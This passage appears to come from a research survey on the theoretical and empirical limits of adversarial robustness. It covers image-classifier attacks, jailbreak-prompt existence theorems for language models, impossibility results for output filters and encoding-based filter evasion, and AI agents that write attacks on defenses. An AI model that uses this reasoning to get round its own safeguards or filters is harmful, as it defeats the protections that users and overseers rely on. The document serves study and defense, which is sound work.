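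*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) extended the result to adversarial examples. Deciding whether some input within $\epsilon$ of a given image gets a different label is NP-complete, and deciding whether there is no such input is coNP-complete. An adversarial example is short evidence that a network is not robust, and anyone can check it by running the network. Unless NP equals coNP, which most computer scientists doubt, some robust networks have no comparably short and checkable proof of their robustness.

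The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that without them the network computes a linear function plus a constant, so each question becomes a linear program that computers solve quickly. But each ReLU unit can be on or off, and a naive check of 300 units may have to solve $2^{300}$ linear programs, a number with 91 digits. The problem remains hard even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange (2021) proved in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that one layer is enough for NP-hardness. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves NP-hardness for deep networks with a single input and only four units per layer. For these networks it is already hard to tell whether the output reaches 0 somewhere or stays at 1/2 or above everywhere, so even approximating the lowest output is hard.

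### What worst-case hardness leaves open

If P ≠ NP, then for every fast verifier there is some network on which it gives no answer or a wrong one. The networks in the proofs encode logic puzzles, and the theorems don't imply that networks trained on photographs are equally hard to verify. Katz and colleagues themselves proved several properties of 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs, because they could ignore many of the units during the search. A developer can also choose a network that is easy to check. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), a general method either takes exponential time in the worst case or uses a fast approximation that leaves some inputs undecided.

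*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that adding a little random noise to a network's weights does not, in general, make the network easy to verify. An adversary picks a network, and random noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$, or about 0.0005, then shifts every weight. No exact verifier has a short expected running time for every choice of starting network, unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. The hard networks therefore do not depend on an exact alignment of their weights, and many networks close to them are also hard. But the adversary still chooses the starting point, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard.

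### Attack and defense as computational problems

An attacker needs one bad input, while a defender needs parameters $\theta$ that work against all of them. Marro and Lombardi express the difference through the order of "there exists" ($\exists$) and "for every" ($\forall$):

$$\text{Attack: }\exists x'\;\; f_\theta(x')\neq f_\theta(x)\qquad\qquad \text{Defense: }\exists\theta\;\forall x'\;\; f_\theta(x')=f_\theta(x)$$

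Here $x'$ ranges over the inputs within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The attack problem is NP-complete. The defense problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, even when the network has to be robust on only one image. Computer scientists believe that such problems would remain hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem instantly.

The theorem has to allow restrictions on the parameters, because a network with every weight at zero would be trivially robust. It also concerns the worst case, in which attacking is intractable too. Marro and Lombardi suggest that the asymmetry helps explain why attackers keep breaking defenses. This is plausible as an intuition, but those attackers used heuristics on ordinary networks, and the theorem does not show that defending an ordinary network is harder than attacking it.

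Their own experiment suggests that attacks on ordinary networks can be much easier than the worst case. They ran seven simple attacks on image classifiers with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and used an exact solver to find the true distance to the nearest error. The best attack result overestimated this distance by an average of 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. These averages omit the 12% of MNIST examples and 16% of CIFAR-10 examples for which the solver did not establish the exact distance. The networks were also tiny by current standards.

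A defense that runs after training can reverse the asymmetry. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack runs an exact attack on every incoming input and refuses to answer if it finds an input within $\epsilon$ that the model labels differently. If an attacker moves $x$ to a point $x'$ within $\epsilon$ that gets a new label, the system refuses $x'$ because the original $x$ is nearby and has a different label. Running this defense is NP-hard, but defeating it with changes larger than $\epsilon$ is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. However, the system also refuses unaltered inputs that are close to a differently labeled one, so with a fragile model it would refuse most inputs.

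### Detecting adversarial examples

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that rejecting adversarial inputs and labeling them correctly are equivalent tasks if computing time doesn't matter. Many researchers have built detectors because rejection looks easier. A detector is robust on an image if it labels the original correctly and, for every change of size up to $\epsilon$, either rejects the result or still labels it correctly. One can turn any such detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust to changes of size up to $\epsilon/2$, with no increase in robust risk.

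The classifier first runs the detector and uses its label if the detector accepts the input. Otherwise, it searches within $\epsilon/2$ of the input for another that the detector accepts, and uses that label. If the detector is robust on the original image, the search always succeeds, because the detector accepts the original and the attacker moved it by at most $\epsilon/2$. Any other accepted input the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$ from the original, and the detector labels every accepted input within that distance correctly. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

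In the other direction, a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ yields a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects an input if any point within $\epsilon/2$ of it has a different label.

The classifier has to search for an accepted input near a rejected one, which can be an intractable problem, so it might take far too long to run. Detection could therefore still be easier in practice. But limits that apply to all classifiers, however slow, also apply to detectors at twice the budget. If no classifier has an adversarial risk below 0.3 at budget $\epsilon$, no detector has one below 0.3 at budget $2\epsilon$. (Tramèr writes $\epsilon/2$ here, but the theorem implies $2\epsilon$.) Results showing only that robust classifiers are hard to compute do not carry over to detectors.

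Tramèr uses the theorem mainly to test whether published claims are plausible. A CIFAR-10 detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best known classifier reached about 79%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art, and later attacks broke many of them completely. The argument assumes that unlimited computing time would not by itself produce such a classifier. Tramèr supports this assumption with evidence that a shortage of training data is what limits robustness, and the construction needs no more data than the detector did. Implying such a classifier is a good reason to distrust a detector's reported results, but it does not prove them false.

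### Prompts that bring out a behavior

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) studies idealized versions of the transformer, the design behind most language models. For some versions, whether any input produces a given result is undecidable, which means no algorithm can correctly determine in every case whether a bad input exists. Limiting the length of the input makes the question decidable, but answering it may take a very large amount of computation.

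Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, instead set out conditions under which a bad prompt must exist. They give every sentence a score from −1 for bad behavior to +1 for good, and write the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

The ill-behaved component $P_-$ has a small weight $\alpha$, and its average score is at most some negative number $\gamma$ whatever the prompt. A prompt changes the odds between the components in proportion to how much more likely it is under $P_-$ than under $P_+$. Suppose that each further sentence of text drawn from $P_-$ raises the logarithm of this ratio by more than $\beta$ on average. Then there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$, with a length in sentences of

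$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac1\alpha+\ln\frac1\epsilon+\ln 4\right)$$

With $\alpha$ at one in a billion, $\beta=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this comes to 2.4, which rounds up to three sentences. Reducing $\alpha$ to one in a trillion raises it only to 3.1. In experiments with Meta's chat model Llama 2 13B, Wolf and colleagues estimated that about three sentences would be enough, and the model's behavior changed at around that length. The estimate is rough because the researchers used specially trained stand-ins for the model's real components, which nobody can extract.

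Common defenses lengthen the required prompt but don't rule it out. If the developer puts fixed instructions ahead of the user's text, the required length grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. If the system generates $n$ answers and returns the best, the length grows by $(\ln n)/\beta$, or less than half a sentence for 100 answers when $\beta=10$. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a limit on prompt length might serve as a guardrail. But the formula gives a sufficient length, and shorter prompts may also work, so a limit below that length doesn't guarantee that attacks will fail.

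The theorem covers every model that meets its assumptions, but those require more than a nonzero probability of bad behavior. Suppose a model ignores its prompt and produces a bad sentence once in a billion times, independently of everything before it. No prompt makes bad behavior more likely, and the model fails the assumptions because it has no component that stays bad throughout a text. The assumptions are more credible for real language models, which do respond to context, but a developer could in principle avoid the theorem's conclusion by removing the ill-behaved component entirely. The theorem also doesn't cover a separate filter that blocks the answer.

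### Judging outputs by their meaning

A filter that looks for banned words misses harmful text that avoids them. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, examined filters meant to judge what an output means. Their first result applies to programs, which many language models can write. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no filter can block every program that behaves harmfully and allow all the others.

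*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) states more generally that if a model can produce every finite string, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs the policy forbids. If no algorithm can decide this, every filter misjudges infinitely many outputs, and a filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs.

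A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still be wrong on only a negligible share of outputs. It could in principle judge every output of up to a million characters correctly and go wrong only on longer ones. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem puts no positive lower bound on average error. A low average error offers little protection against an attacker who looks for the exceptions. But if output length is capped, there are only finitely many possible outputs, so a perfect filter exists for any fixed list of forbidden ones, though it may be impossible to build in practice. Glukhov and colleagues likewise concede that undecidability does not strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite.

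The second theorem is meant to cover outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer using any reversible code, and that the user may know how to decode it. Any harmless text could then encode a forbidden one. If the filter must block every text that some user could decode into a forbidden one, it has to block everything or nothing. This does not contradict the result for fixed lists, because here whether a text must be blocked depends on what its reader knows.

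The assumption about codes is very strong. If a private code turns "good morning" into a forbidden recipe, the recipe is already in the code, and the model's answer adds almost nothing. A realistic attacker would have to choose a general-purpose code without knowing the answer. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a model may misapply a code. Their theorem therefore shows that a text alone may not reveal what it will mean to its reader, but it does not estimate how often actual filters fail.

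Exact control is possible for narrower tasks. A system that returns only answers from a pre-approved list can enforce the list perfectly, though this makes it much less useful. Amer and colleagues also prove that a monitor can exactly enforce a list of forbidden actions if it sees each action of a running program and can stop it. This helps with software agents, but not when the harm comes from what a person does after reading the answer.

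### Filters weaker than the model

Companies often want a filter that uses much less computation than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a filter can fail badly even if a perfect filter exists. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic messages that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computing time that extra processors cannot shorten. Given any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are then a model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can tell apart from the innocent ones, because only the model has enough computing time to uncover the hidden instruction.

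For this model, if the filter lets through 99% of the innocent prompts, it also lets through close to 99% of the harmful ones.

But the theorem guarantees only that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues admit that their model may behave in a contrived way, and the proof doesn't show that ordinary training would produce anything similar. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, and cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts. This precedent is a reason for caution about models from untrusted sources, but a developer can't use it to estimate how often a filter will fail on an ordinary model. Attackers have already bypassed real filters by simpler means.

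A developer could also give the filter as much computing time as the model. Ball and colleagues object that one might then use the filter in place of the untrusted model. This objection isn't entirely convincing, because a filter only has to answer yes or no and may be easier to trust than a system that writes whole answers. They also prove that no filter of any practical speed succeeds, but only for models that share a secret with the attacker or publish an encryption key for attackers to use. All of the prompt theorems concern filters without access to the model's internal computations, so a monitor with that access might do better.

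For output filters, Ball and colleagues prove that for every model there is a second one, about equally fast, whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The harmful model is again designed for the proof, and so is the standard of harm, which neither the model nor the filter has access to. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is simple to build where harm is easy to recognize in the text itself.

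*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that no wrapper, a defense that rewrites a prompt before the model receives it, removes all failures if it is continuous and preserves the model's usefulness. A wrapper is continuous if small changes to the prompt lead to small changes in the rewritten version. A continuous wrapper that leaves every safe prompt unchanged must also leave the prompts on the edge of the safe region unchanged, including any that cause a failure. The theorem does not apply to many ordinary filters, because a filter that passes one prompt and refuses a nearly identical one is not continuous.

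## Experiments in which stronger attacks overturn results on image classifiers

Worst-case theorems leave open how well attacks measure the risk of the classifiers people actually build. Researchers have tested this by attacking published defenses a second time. They keep the trained model, the test images and the threat model fixed, and change only the attack. If a new attack $f_2$ succeeds on more images than the original attack $f_1$, the original test underestimated the risk by at least the difference:

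$$L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta,f_1)\;\ge\;\hat L(\theta,f_2)-\hat L(\theta,f_1)$$

The left side is the model's obscurity to the first attack, and the inequality holds because the risk measured by any attack cannot exceed the true risk $L$. Both attacks must use the same threat model, because a failure under larger changes would not contradict a claim about small ones.

Many of these experiments use projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues:

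$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x\ell)\big)$$

The attack takes a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the step leaves the allowed neighborhood, $\Pi$ replaces the result with the nearest image inside it, and the attack continues from there.

### How a flat loss can hide an error

Suppose an input is a single number. A classifier is right about every input below 0.6 and wrong from 0.6 upward, and its loss rises steadily as the input increases. The attacker starts at 0.5 and may move by up to 0.2. The slope of the loss at 0.5 is positive, so PGD increases the input and soon reaches an error.

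Now a developer adds a defense that rounds every input to one decimal place before classifying it. The loss becomes a step function that is flat from 0.45 to just below 0.55. The slope at 0.5 is zero, so PGD doesn't move, and the tester records the input as robust. But the defense rounds 0.55 up to 0.6, which the classifier gets wrong. The nearest error is now 0.05 away instead of 0.1, so the defended model is easier to fool than the original, even though it looks safer in the test.

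Rounding is the simplest form of gradient masking. A defense can also mask gradients by adding randomness, which makes them noisy, or by running a long computation in which they shrink toward zero.

An attacker can get around a flat step by comparing the loss at points farther apart. In the example, the loss at 0.6 is higher than at 0.4, so the attacker should move right. The attacker can also leave out the rounding when computing slopes and put it back when checking whether the attack worked. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used a general version of this second method in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

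### Defenses that failed a second test

Uesato and colleagues attacked real defenses by comparing distant points. Their attack, SPSA, raises a random set of pixel values and lowers the rest, then does the reverse, and compares the losses on the two resulting images. Averaging over many such pairs gives a direction in which to change the image, without computing any gradients. They used SPSA where gradients were missing or useless and gradient attacks elsewhere. The test images came from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

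| Defense | Images and $\ell_\infty$ budget | Accuracy under the original type of attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | under 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | 47% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | under 1% |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |

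PixelDefend uses a statistical model of images to adjust each input so that it is more typical of the training data. Useful gradients vanish through this long optimization, but the SPSA attack works without them. The same statistical model had also seemed to be a good detector, flagging 99.7% of adversarial examples with a false alarm rate of 1%, but it caught none when the attack aimed for both a wrong label and a typical-looking image.

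The guided denoiser is a neural network that cleans an image and passes it to a classifier. Together they form one larger network, whose gradients are not masked. In the original test, the researchers attacked the defended system with adversarial examples made for the classifier alone. Running PGD on the whole system reduced its accuracy to zero.

The denoiser had won a competition against more than 100 attacks whose makers could not see the defense. Uesato and colleagues accept that it and similar methods brought real progress against such attackers, but the 75% accuracy did not indicate how well it would do against an attacker who knows how it works.

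Uesato and colleagues chose most of these defenses because they suspected that the original attacks had missed errors, so the table confirms their suspicions but doesn't show what share of all defenses are weak. Larger collections of broken defenses have the same limitation. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that Athalye and colleagues broke eight defenses and that a 2020 paper by Tramèr and others, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen. It counts over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective. The thirteen are more worrying than the eight because several of their developers had already tried their own adaptive attacks, and a developer whose attack fails has little reason to look for a better one.

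### Random changes to the input

Random resizing is one of many defenses that alter each input at random before classifying it. Attackers usually generate many random versions of the input at every step and average their gradients. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested whether this averaging was necessary. They took five defenses that earlier researchers had broken using 10 to 1,000 random versions per step, and attacked them again using only one. After they adjusted the size and number of steps, the attacks succeeded between 96.1% and 100% of the time, because the random differences average out over many small steps. Most of these defenses were therefore too weak to stop even an attack that ignored the randomness.

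More randomness can make an attack harder to build. It took researchers three years to break BaRT, which combines 25 types of random transformation. But more randomness also makes ordinary images harder to classify, so developers train the model to ignore the transformations. Gao and colleagues prove for a simple task that the protection disappears once the model ignores them.

In their task, each input is a number from one of two classes, centered at −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier classifies each number by its sign. By their formulas, it is right 84% of the time without an attack, and 82% of those right answers survive if an attacker can shift each input by 0.5. Adding random noise with a mean and standard deviation of 1 raises the surviving share to 86% but lowers ordinary accuracy to 71%. Retraining the classifier for the noise recovers some accuracy and lowers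 the surviving share to 84%. Taking a majority vote over many noisy copies of each input then restores the original classifier, so the figures return to 84% and 82%.

Gao and colleagues count only inputs that the model gets right before the attack. Adversarial risk counts all inputs, and by that measure the noise never helps in this example. It lowers robust accuracy from 69% to 61%, and retraining and voting only recover the loss. Randomized smoothing, unlike these defenses, permits a proof of robustness.

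### AutoAttack and RobustBench

When researchers choose their own attacks, a step size that is too large or a run that is too short can make a weak defense look strong. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to remove these choices. It runs four attacks with automatic settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Three of the attacks follow gradients in different ways. The fourth changes random square patches and uses only the model's outputs, so masked gradients do not stop it. In a large retest of published defenses, almost all had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than their original papers reported.

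RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It excludes models that use randomness or run an optimization on each input, because such defenses often hinder gradient attacks without removing the errors. This rule would exclude random resizing and PixelDefend. The maintainers also ask for adaptive attacks on the models they list, since developers might otherwise tune their defenses to AutoAttack.

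Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the best of RobustBench's 98 CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 budget, a large network called MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, has 75.28% accuracy under attack. The best accuracy in 2021 was around 66%. The network's adversarial risk on the test images is therefore at least 24.72%, although a classifier with zero risk on the CIFAR-10 training images is possible at this budget.

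The usual perturbation budget for ImageNet is 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists robust accuracies of 62.3% for the network Swin-L and 60.1% for ConvNeXt-L. Both networks are near the top of the field, but the leaderboard also contains modified versions of them that may do better. The figures come from 1,000 images, so sampling error alone could move either by about three percentage points.

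### A defense that AutoAttack misjudged

A recent type of defense shows what can go wrong with a fixed test. It adds a "dummy" class for every real class, so a model for ten classes has twenty possible outputs. During training, ordinary cat photographs get the label "cat" and adversarial versions get "dummy cat". When the trained model outputs "dummy cat", the system converts this back to "cat".

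Suppose the model scores a photograph 5 for cat, 2 for dummy cat and 1 for dog. AutoAttack searches for a change to the image that raises any other label above cat, and the training has made dummy cat the easiest to raise. The attack might end with scores of 2, 4 and 1. It has succeeded by its own criterion, because dummy cat now scores above cat, but the system still outputs "cat", so the tester counts the image as robust.

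Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, changed the attack's goal so that it succeeds only if a wrong real class, such as dog, scores higher than both cat and dummy cat. The attack lowers both of these scores at once, with more weight on whichever is currently higher. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the leading version of the defense had a robust accuracy of 58.61% under AutoAttack. The new attack reduced this to 32.01% with 100 steps and to 29.52% with 1,000 steps. The robust accuracy of two other versions fell from 57.18% to 31.32% and from 50.18% to 39.83%.

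More computing time would not have fixed the original test. AutoAttack had used 4,900 steps, and the new attack surpassed its result within three. Yu and colleagues write that AutoAttack "certifies" the defense at 58.61%, but no attack can certify robustness.

The dummy classes may even have made the network less robust. Jung and Szyller trained the same type of network with ordinary adversarial training and measured a robust accuracy of 49.43%. That figure comes from a separate experiment with a different attack, so the comparison is rough. But a gap of 20 percentage points in favor of ordinary training makes it hard to argue that the dummy classes added any robustness. The dummy classes may have improved accuracy on unaltered images, where the defended network scored 88.81% and the ordinary one 84.22%.

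### What the planted examples measured

The canary audit by Jung and Szyller also produced a large gap, between 36.82% for an ordinary attack and 91.10% for the attack on the mislabeled canaries. Unlike the gap for the dummy classes, this one doesn't measure how many errors the ordinary attack missed, because the audit changed the inputs under attack. The canaries were also easy targets, because other training images with correct labels were already pulling the network's answers back toward the true ones.

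The two percentages also exclude different examples. The network learned the false label for only 67.4% of the canaries, and Jung and Szyller dropped the rest before computing the 91.10%. The audit succeeded on about 61% of all the canaries. The ordinary figure excludes images that the model gets wrong without any attack, and including them raises the measured risk on the test set to 48.69%.

These exclusions matter when comparing defenses. The audit succeeded on similar shares of all planted canaries for the TRADES version of adversarial training (63%) and the standard version (61%). With the exclusions, the success rates are 64.29% for TRADES and 91.10% for the standard version, which makes TRADES seem far better. The TRADES network had learned 98% of its canaries, so the difference comes almost entirely from excluding the canaries that the standard network never learned.

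### Attacks written by AI systems

Breaking a defense usually takes an expert, who has to get someone else's research code running, work out why an attack fails and build a new one. *AutoAdvExBench* tests how well language models can do this work. It contains 51 implementations of published defenses and 24 more that researchers rewrote as clear exercises for students. An agent, meaning a language model that can write and run code, receives a defense's code and 1,000 images. It counts as breaking the defense if its attack reduces accuracy to less than half of the accuracy on unaltered images.

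In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, the best agent broke 11 of the 51 published defenses. Carlini and colleagues found that it could run 31 of the 51 in a usable form, compute gradients for 22, make a one-step attack work on 13, and make a full attack work on 11. Software problems caused much of the trouble. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the programming library TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version does not have.

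The agents improved within months. By July 2025, a combination of agents could break 37% of the published defenses and 87% of the exercises (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), and Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the published defenses. Much stronger models have appeared since then, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that invented attack algorithms which outperformed more than 30 existing methods, although the targets were language models.

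The 63% of published defenses that the agents did not break may be no safer than the others, since an agent that cannot run the code learns nothing about the model. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a successful attack in the benchmark does not prove a defense is broken, because they may have simplified the defense or chosen poor settings for it.

Many defenses never get a second test. The benchmark's builders found 211 suitable papers with public code, but could reproduce the defenses from only 46 of them. Automated attackers could help with this backlog. The March agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, so a journal could afford to run one on every submission. That would catch some weak defenses before publication and tighten the lower bounds on risk for the rest.

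### The record of adversarial training

Adversarial training has held up better than any other defense in these experiments. Uesato and colleagues checked whether an adversarially trained network had learned to mask its gradients, though they had no prior reason to suspect it. The network was 47% accurate under a gradient attack and 51% accurate under SPSA. SPSA succeeded where the gradient attack failed on only 0.2% of images, so combining the two attacks would have lowered the 47% by only a fraction of a point. All the RobustBench models in Bunzel's comparison use some form of adversarial training, including the one with 75.28%.

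Adversarial training works against hidden errors because it depends on finding them. If the gradients became useless, the attack used in training would stop producing good examples for the network to learn from. This safeguard is weaker when the training attack takes only one step. Networks trained that way can learn to mask their gradients around the starting point, so developers use several steps or random starting points.

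Bunzel shows how much ordinary accuracy these models lose. The most robust CIFAR-10 model is right on 93.6% of unaltered images, compared with 99.5% for the best model of any kind, so it makes about 13 times as many errors. Part of this gap exists because the most accurate models use better network designs. Across all the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, the average loss is 12.0 percentage points compared with the best ordinary model and 7.6 compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

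Calling a method adversarial training doesn't guarantee that it makes a network robust either. The dummy-class networks were also adversarially trained, but their developers' modifications to the training caused AutoAttack to overestimate their robustness. The robust accuracies also don't apply to kinds of image changes that the training left out.

### Why a break counts for more than survival

Anyone can verify that an attack succeeded by running the model on the altered images. If PixelDefend classifies fewer than 10% of images correctly under one attack that the threat model allows, its robust accuracy cannot be 75%, and no later experiment with the same model and threat model can change that.

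A failed attack produces no adversarial example to check. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the attack would have found adversarial examples if there were any. Testers can partly answer this by raising the perturbation budget until every classifier must fail, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues advised in 2019. An attack that still fails is defective, but one that succeeds may miss errors at the original, smaller budget, where they are harder to find.

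A long record of failed attacks can't be turned into a probability the way random test results can. If a model classifies 3,000 random images without a mistake, we can say with 95% confidence that its ordinary error rate is below about 0.1%, because the images are independent draws from the population of interest. Attacks are not independent. Researchers build them from earlier attacks and give them the same goals, so they tend to miss the same weaknesses. For example, four of the attacks that Yu and colleagues ran on the leading dummy-class defense, including AutoAttack, left its robust accuracy between 58% and 74%. All four tried to defeat the label "cat" without also defeating "dummy cat", so together they provided little more evidence of robustness than one attack would have.

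## Experiments on whether robustness to one attack carries over to another

Adversarial training raises accuracy on images changed by at most 8/255, and the gain holds against the best known attacks within that limit. But an attacker may also rotate an image, repaint a few pixels or cover it with snow. To find out whether the robustness extends to such changes, researchers train a model against one kind of attack and test it against another.

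### Converting one distance into another

Sometimes no experiment is needed, because one set of allowed changes contains another. If set $B$ contains every change in set $A$, the adversarial risk under $A$ cannot exceed the risk under $B$, so a guarantee for $B$ also covers $A$.

Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by $\delta$ moves it a Euclidean distance of $\delta\sqrt{3072}$, or about $55\delta$. A guarantee for every change up to a distance of 0.5 therefore covers $\ell_\infty$ changes only up to

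$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{3072}}\approx 0.0090\approx\frac{2.3}{255}$$

Covering the usual test budget of 8/255 would take a radius of 1.74. In larger images, the same radius covers a smaller change to each value. A 224-by-224 color photograph has 150,528 values, so a radius of 0.5 covers a change to each of about a third of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, which is less than an image file can record.

Converting an $\ell_\infty$ guarantee into a Euclidean one loses even more. A Euclidean attacker can put the whole budget into a single value, so an $\ell_\infty$ guarantee of 8/255 covers Euclidean distances only up to 0.031. With a Euclidean budget of 0.5, the attacker could change one value by half its range.

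Suppose the attacker may choose either kind of change for each image. The image then fails if either kind works, so with errors counted as 0 or 1,

$$\max(L_A,L_B)\;\le\;L_{A\cup B}\;\le\;L_A+L_B$$

If a model's adversarial risk is 30% under one type of attack and 35% under another, its risk when an attacker can use either is between 35% and 65%. The 65% limit is guaranteed only if the two figures are true risks or proven upper bounds on them. Risks measured by running attacks may be too low, so their sum isn't a guaranteed upper limit.

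### A task in which two kinds of robustness conflict

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that robustness to one attacker can rule out robustness to another. It uses the task of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature that matches the label 70% of the time and thousands of weak ones that lean slightly toward it. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker can reverse all the weak features but hardly affects the strong one. Tramèr and Boneh added an $\ell_1$ attacker, who can make any changes whose absolute sizes add up to at most 2. This is enough to flip the strong feature from −1 to +1, but it makes almost no difference when spread over thousands of weak features.

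According to the theorem, every classifier has an average risk of at least 1/2 across the two attackers, which is no better than giving every input the same label. A short argument shows why:

1. Take inputs with the label +1 and let the $\ell_\infty$ attacker reverse the weak features. The strong feature is still +1 in 70% of cases, and the weak features now lean toward −1.
2. Take inputs with the label −1 and let the $\ell_1$ attacker flip the strong feature. It is now +1 in 70% of cases, and the weak features still lean toward −1.
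3. The two groups of altered inputs have exactly the same distribution but opposite labels. Any classifier's accuracies on them therefore add up to at most 1.
4. The same holds with the labels exchanged, so the average accuracy over both attackers is at most 1/2.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a slightly weaker result for $\ell_\infty$ changes combined with small rotations and shifts. They caution that such tasks are much simpler than real data, so the conflict may be avoidable for photographs.

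### Training against several kinds of attack

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 and an $\ell_1$ budget of 7.84. A network trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks was 71.0% accurate against them. Its accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose between $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes, and to 8.7% when the choice was between $\ell_\infty$ changes and small rotations and shifts.

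Training on both kinds worked much better. For each training image, the researchers ran both attacks and used the more damaging result. This raised the 16.4% to 61.1% and the 8.7% to 65.7%. Networks trained on one kind alone had reached 71.0% against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 66.2% against $\ell_1$ attacks, so the 61.1% from training on both was about five percentage points below the lower of these.

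The handwritten digits of MNIST were harder. A network trained on $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks together was only about 50% accurate against the three, partly because the training had led it to mask its gradients, which adversarial training usually discourages. Most pixels in these images are black, and the network ignored any value below a threshold that an $\ell_\infty$ attacker could not reach. The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attackers can raise a few pixels well above the threshold, but the loss is flat below it, so gradient-based attacks missed many errors that gradient-free attacks found.

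A network trained on both rotations and $\ell_\infty$ changes may not withstand a mixture of the two. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker use part of the allowed perturbation for a rotation and the rest for $\ell_\infty$ changes. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 65.7% to 56.0%, and a similar network's accuracy on MNIST from 83.8% to 62.6%. The mixed changes belong to neither of the original sets, so the formula for combined risk does not cover them.

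### Attacks left out of training

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of six attacks that developers are supposed to keep out of training. One makes $\ell_1$ changes, and the others warp the image, alter its JPEG compression, or add fog, snow or a striped texture. Each attack optimizes its distortion against the model. The snow attack, for instance, adjusts the brightness and direction of the snowflakes.

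For each attack $A$, the benchmark compares a model's accuracy at six strengths with the best accuracy that adversarial training on that very attack achieved:

$$\text{score}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{accuracy of the model at strength }\epsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{best accuracy after training on }A\text{ at strength }\epsilon_k}$$

A score of 100 means the model does as well as one trained for the attack. Kang and colleagues tested networks on 100 of ImageNet's classes after $\ell_\infty$ training at different budgets:

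| $\ell_\infty$ budget in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against $\ell_\infty$ attacks | Average score against the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

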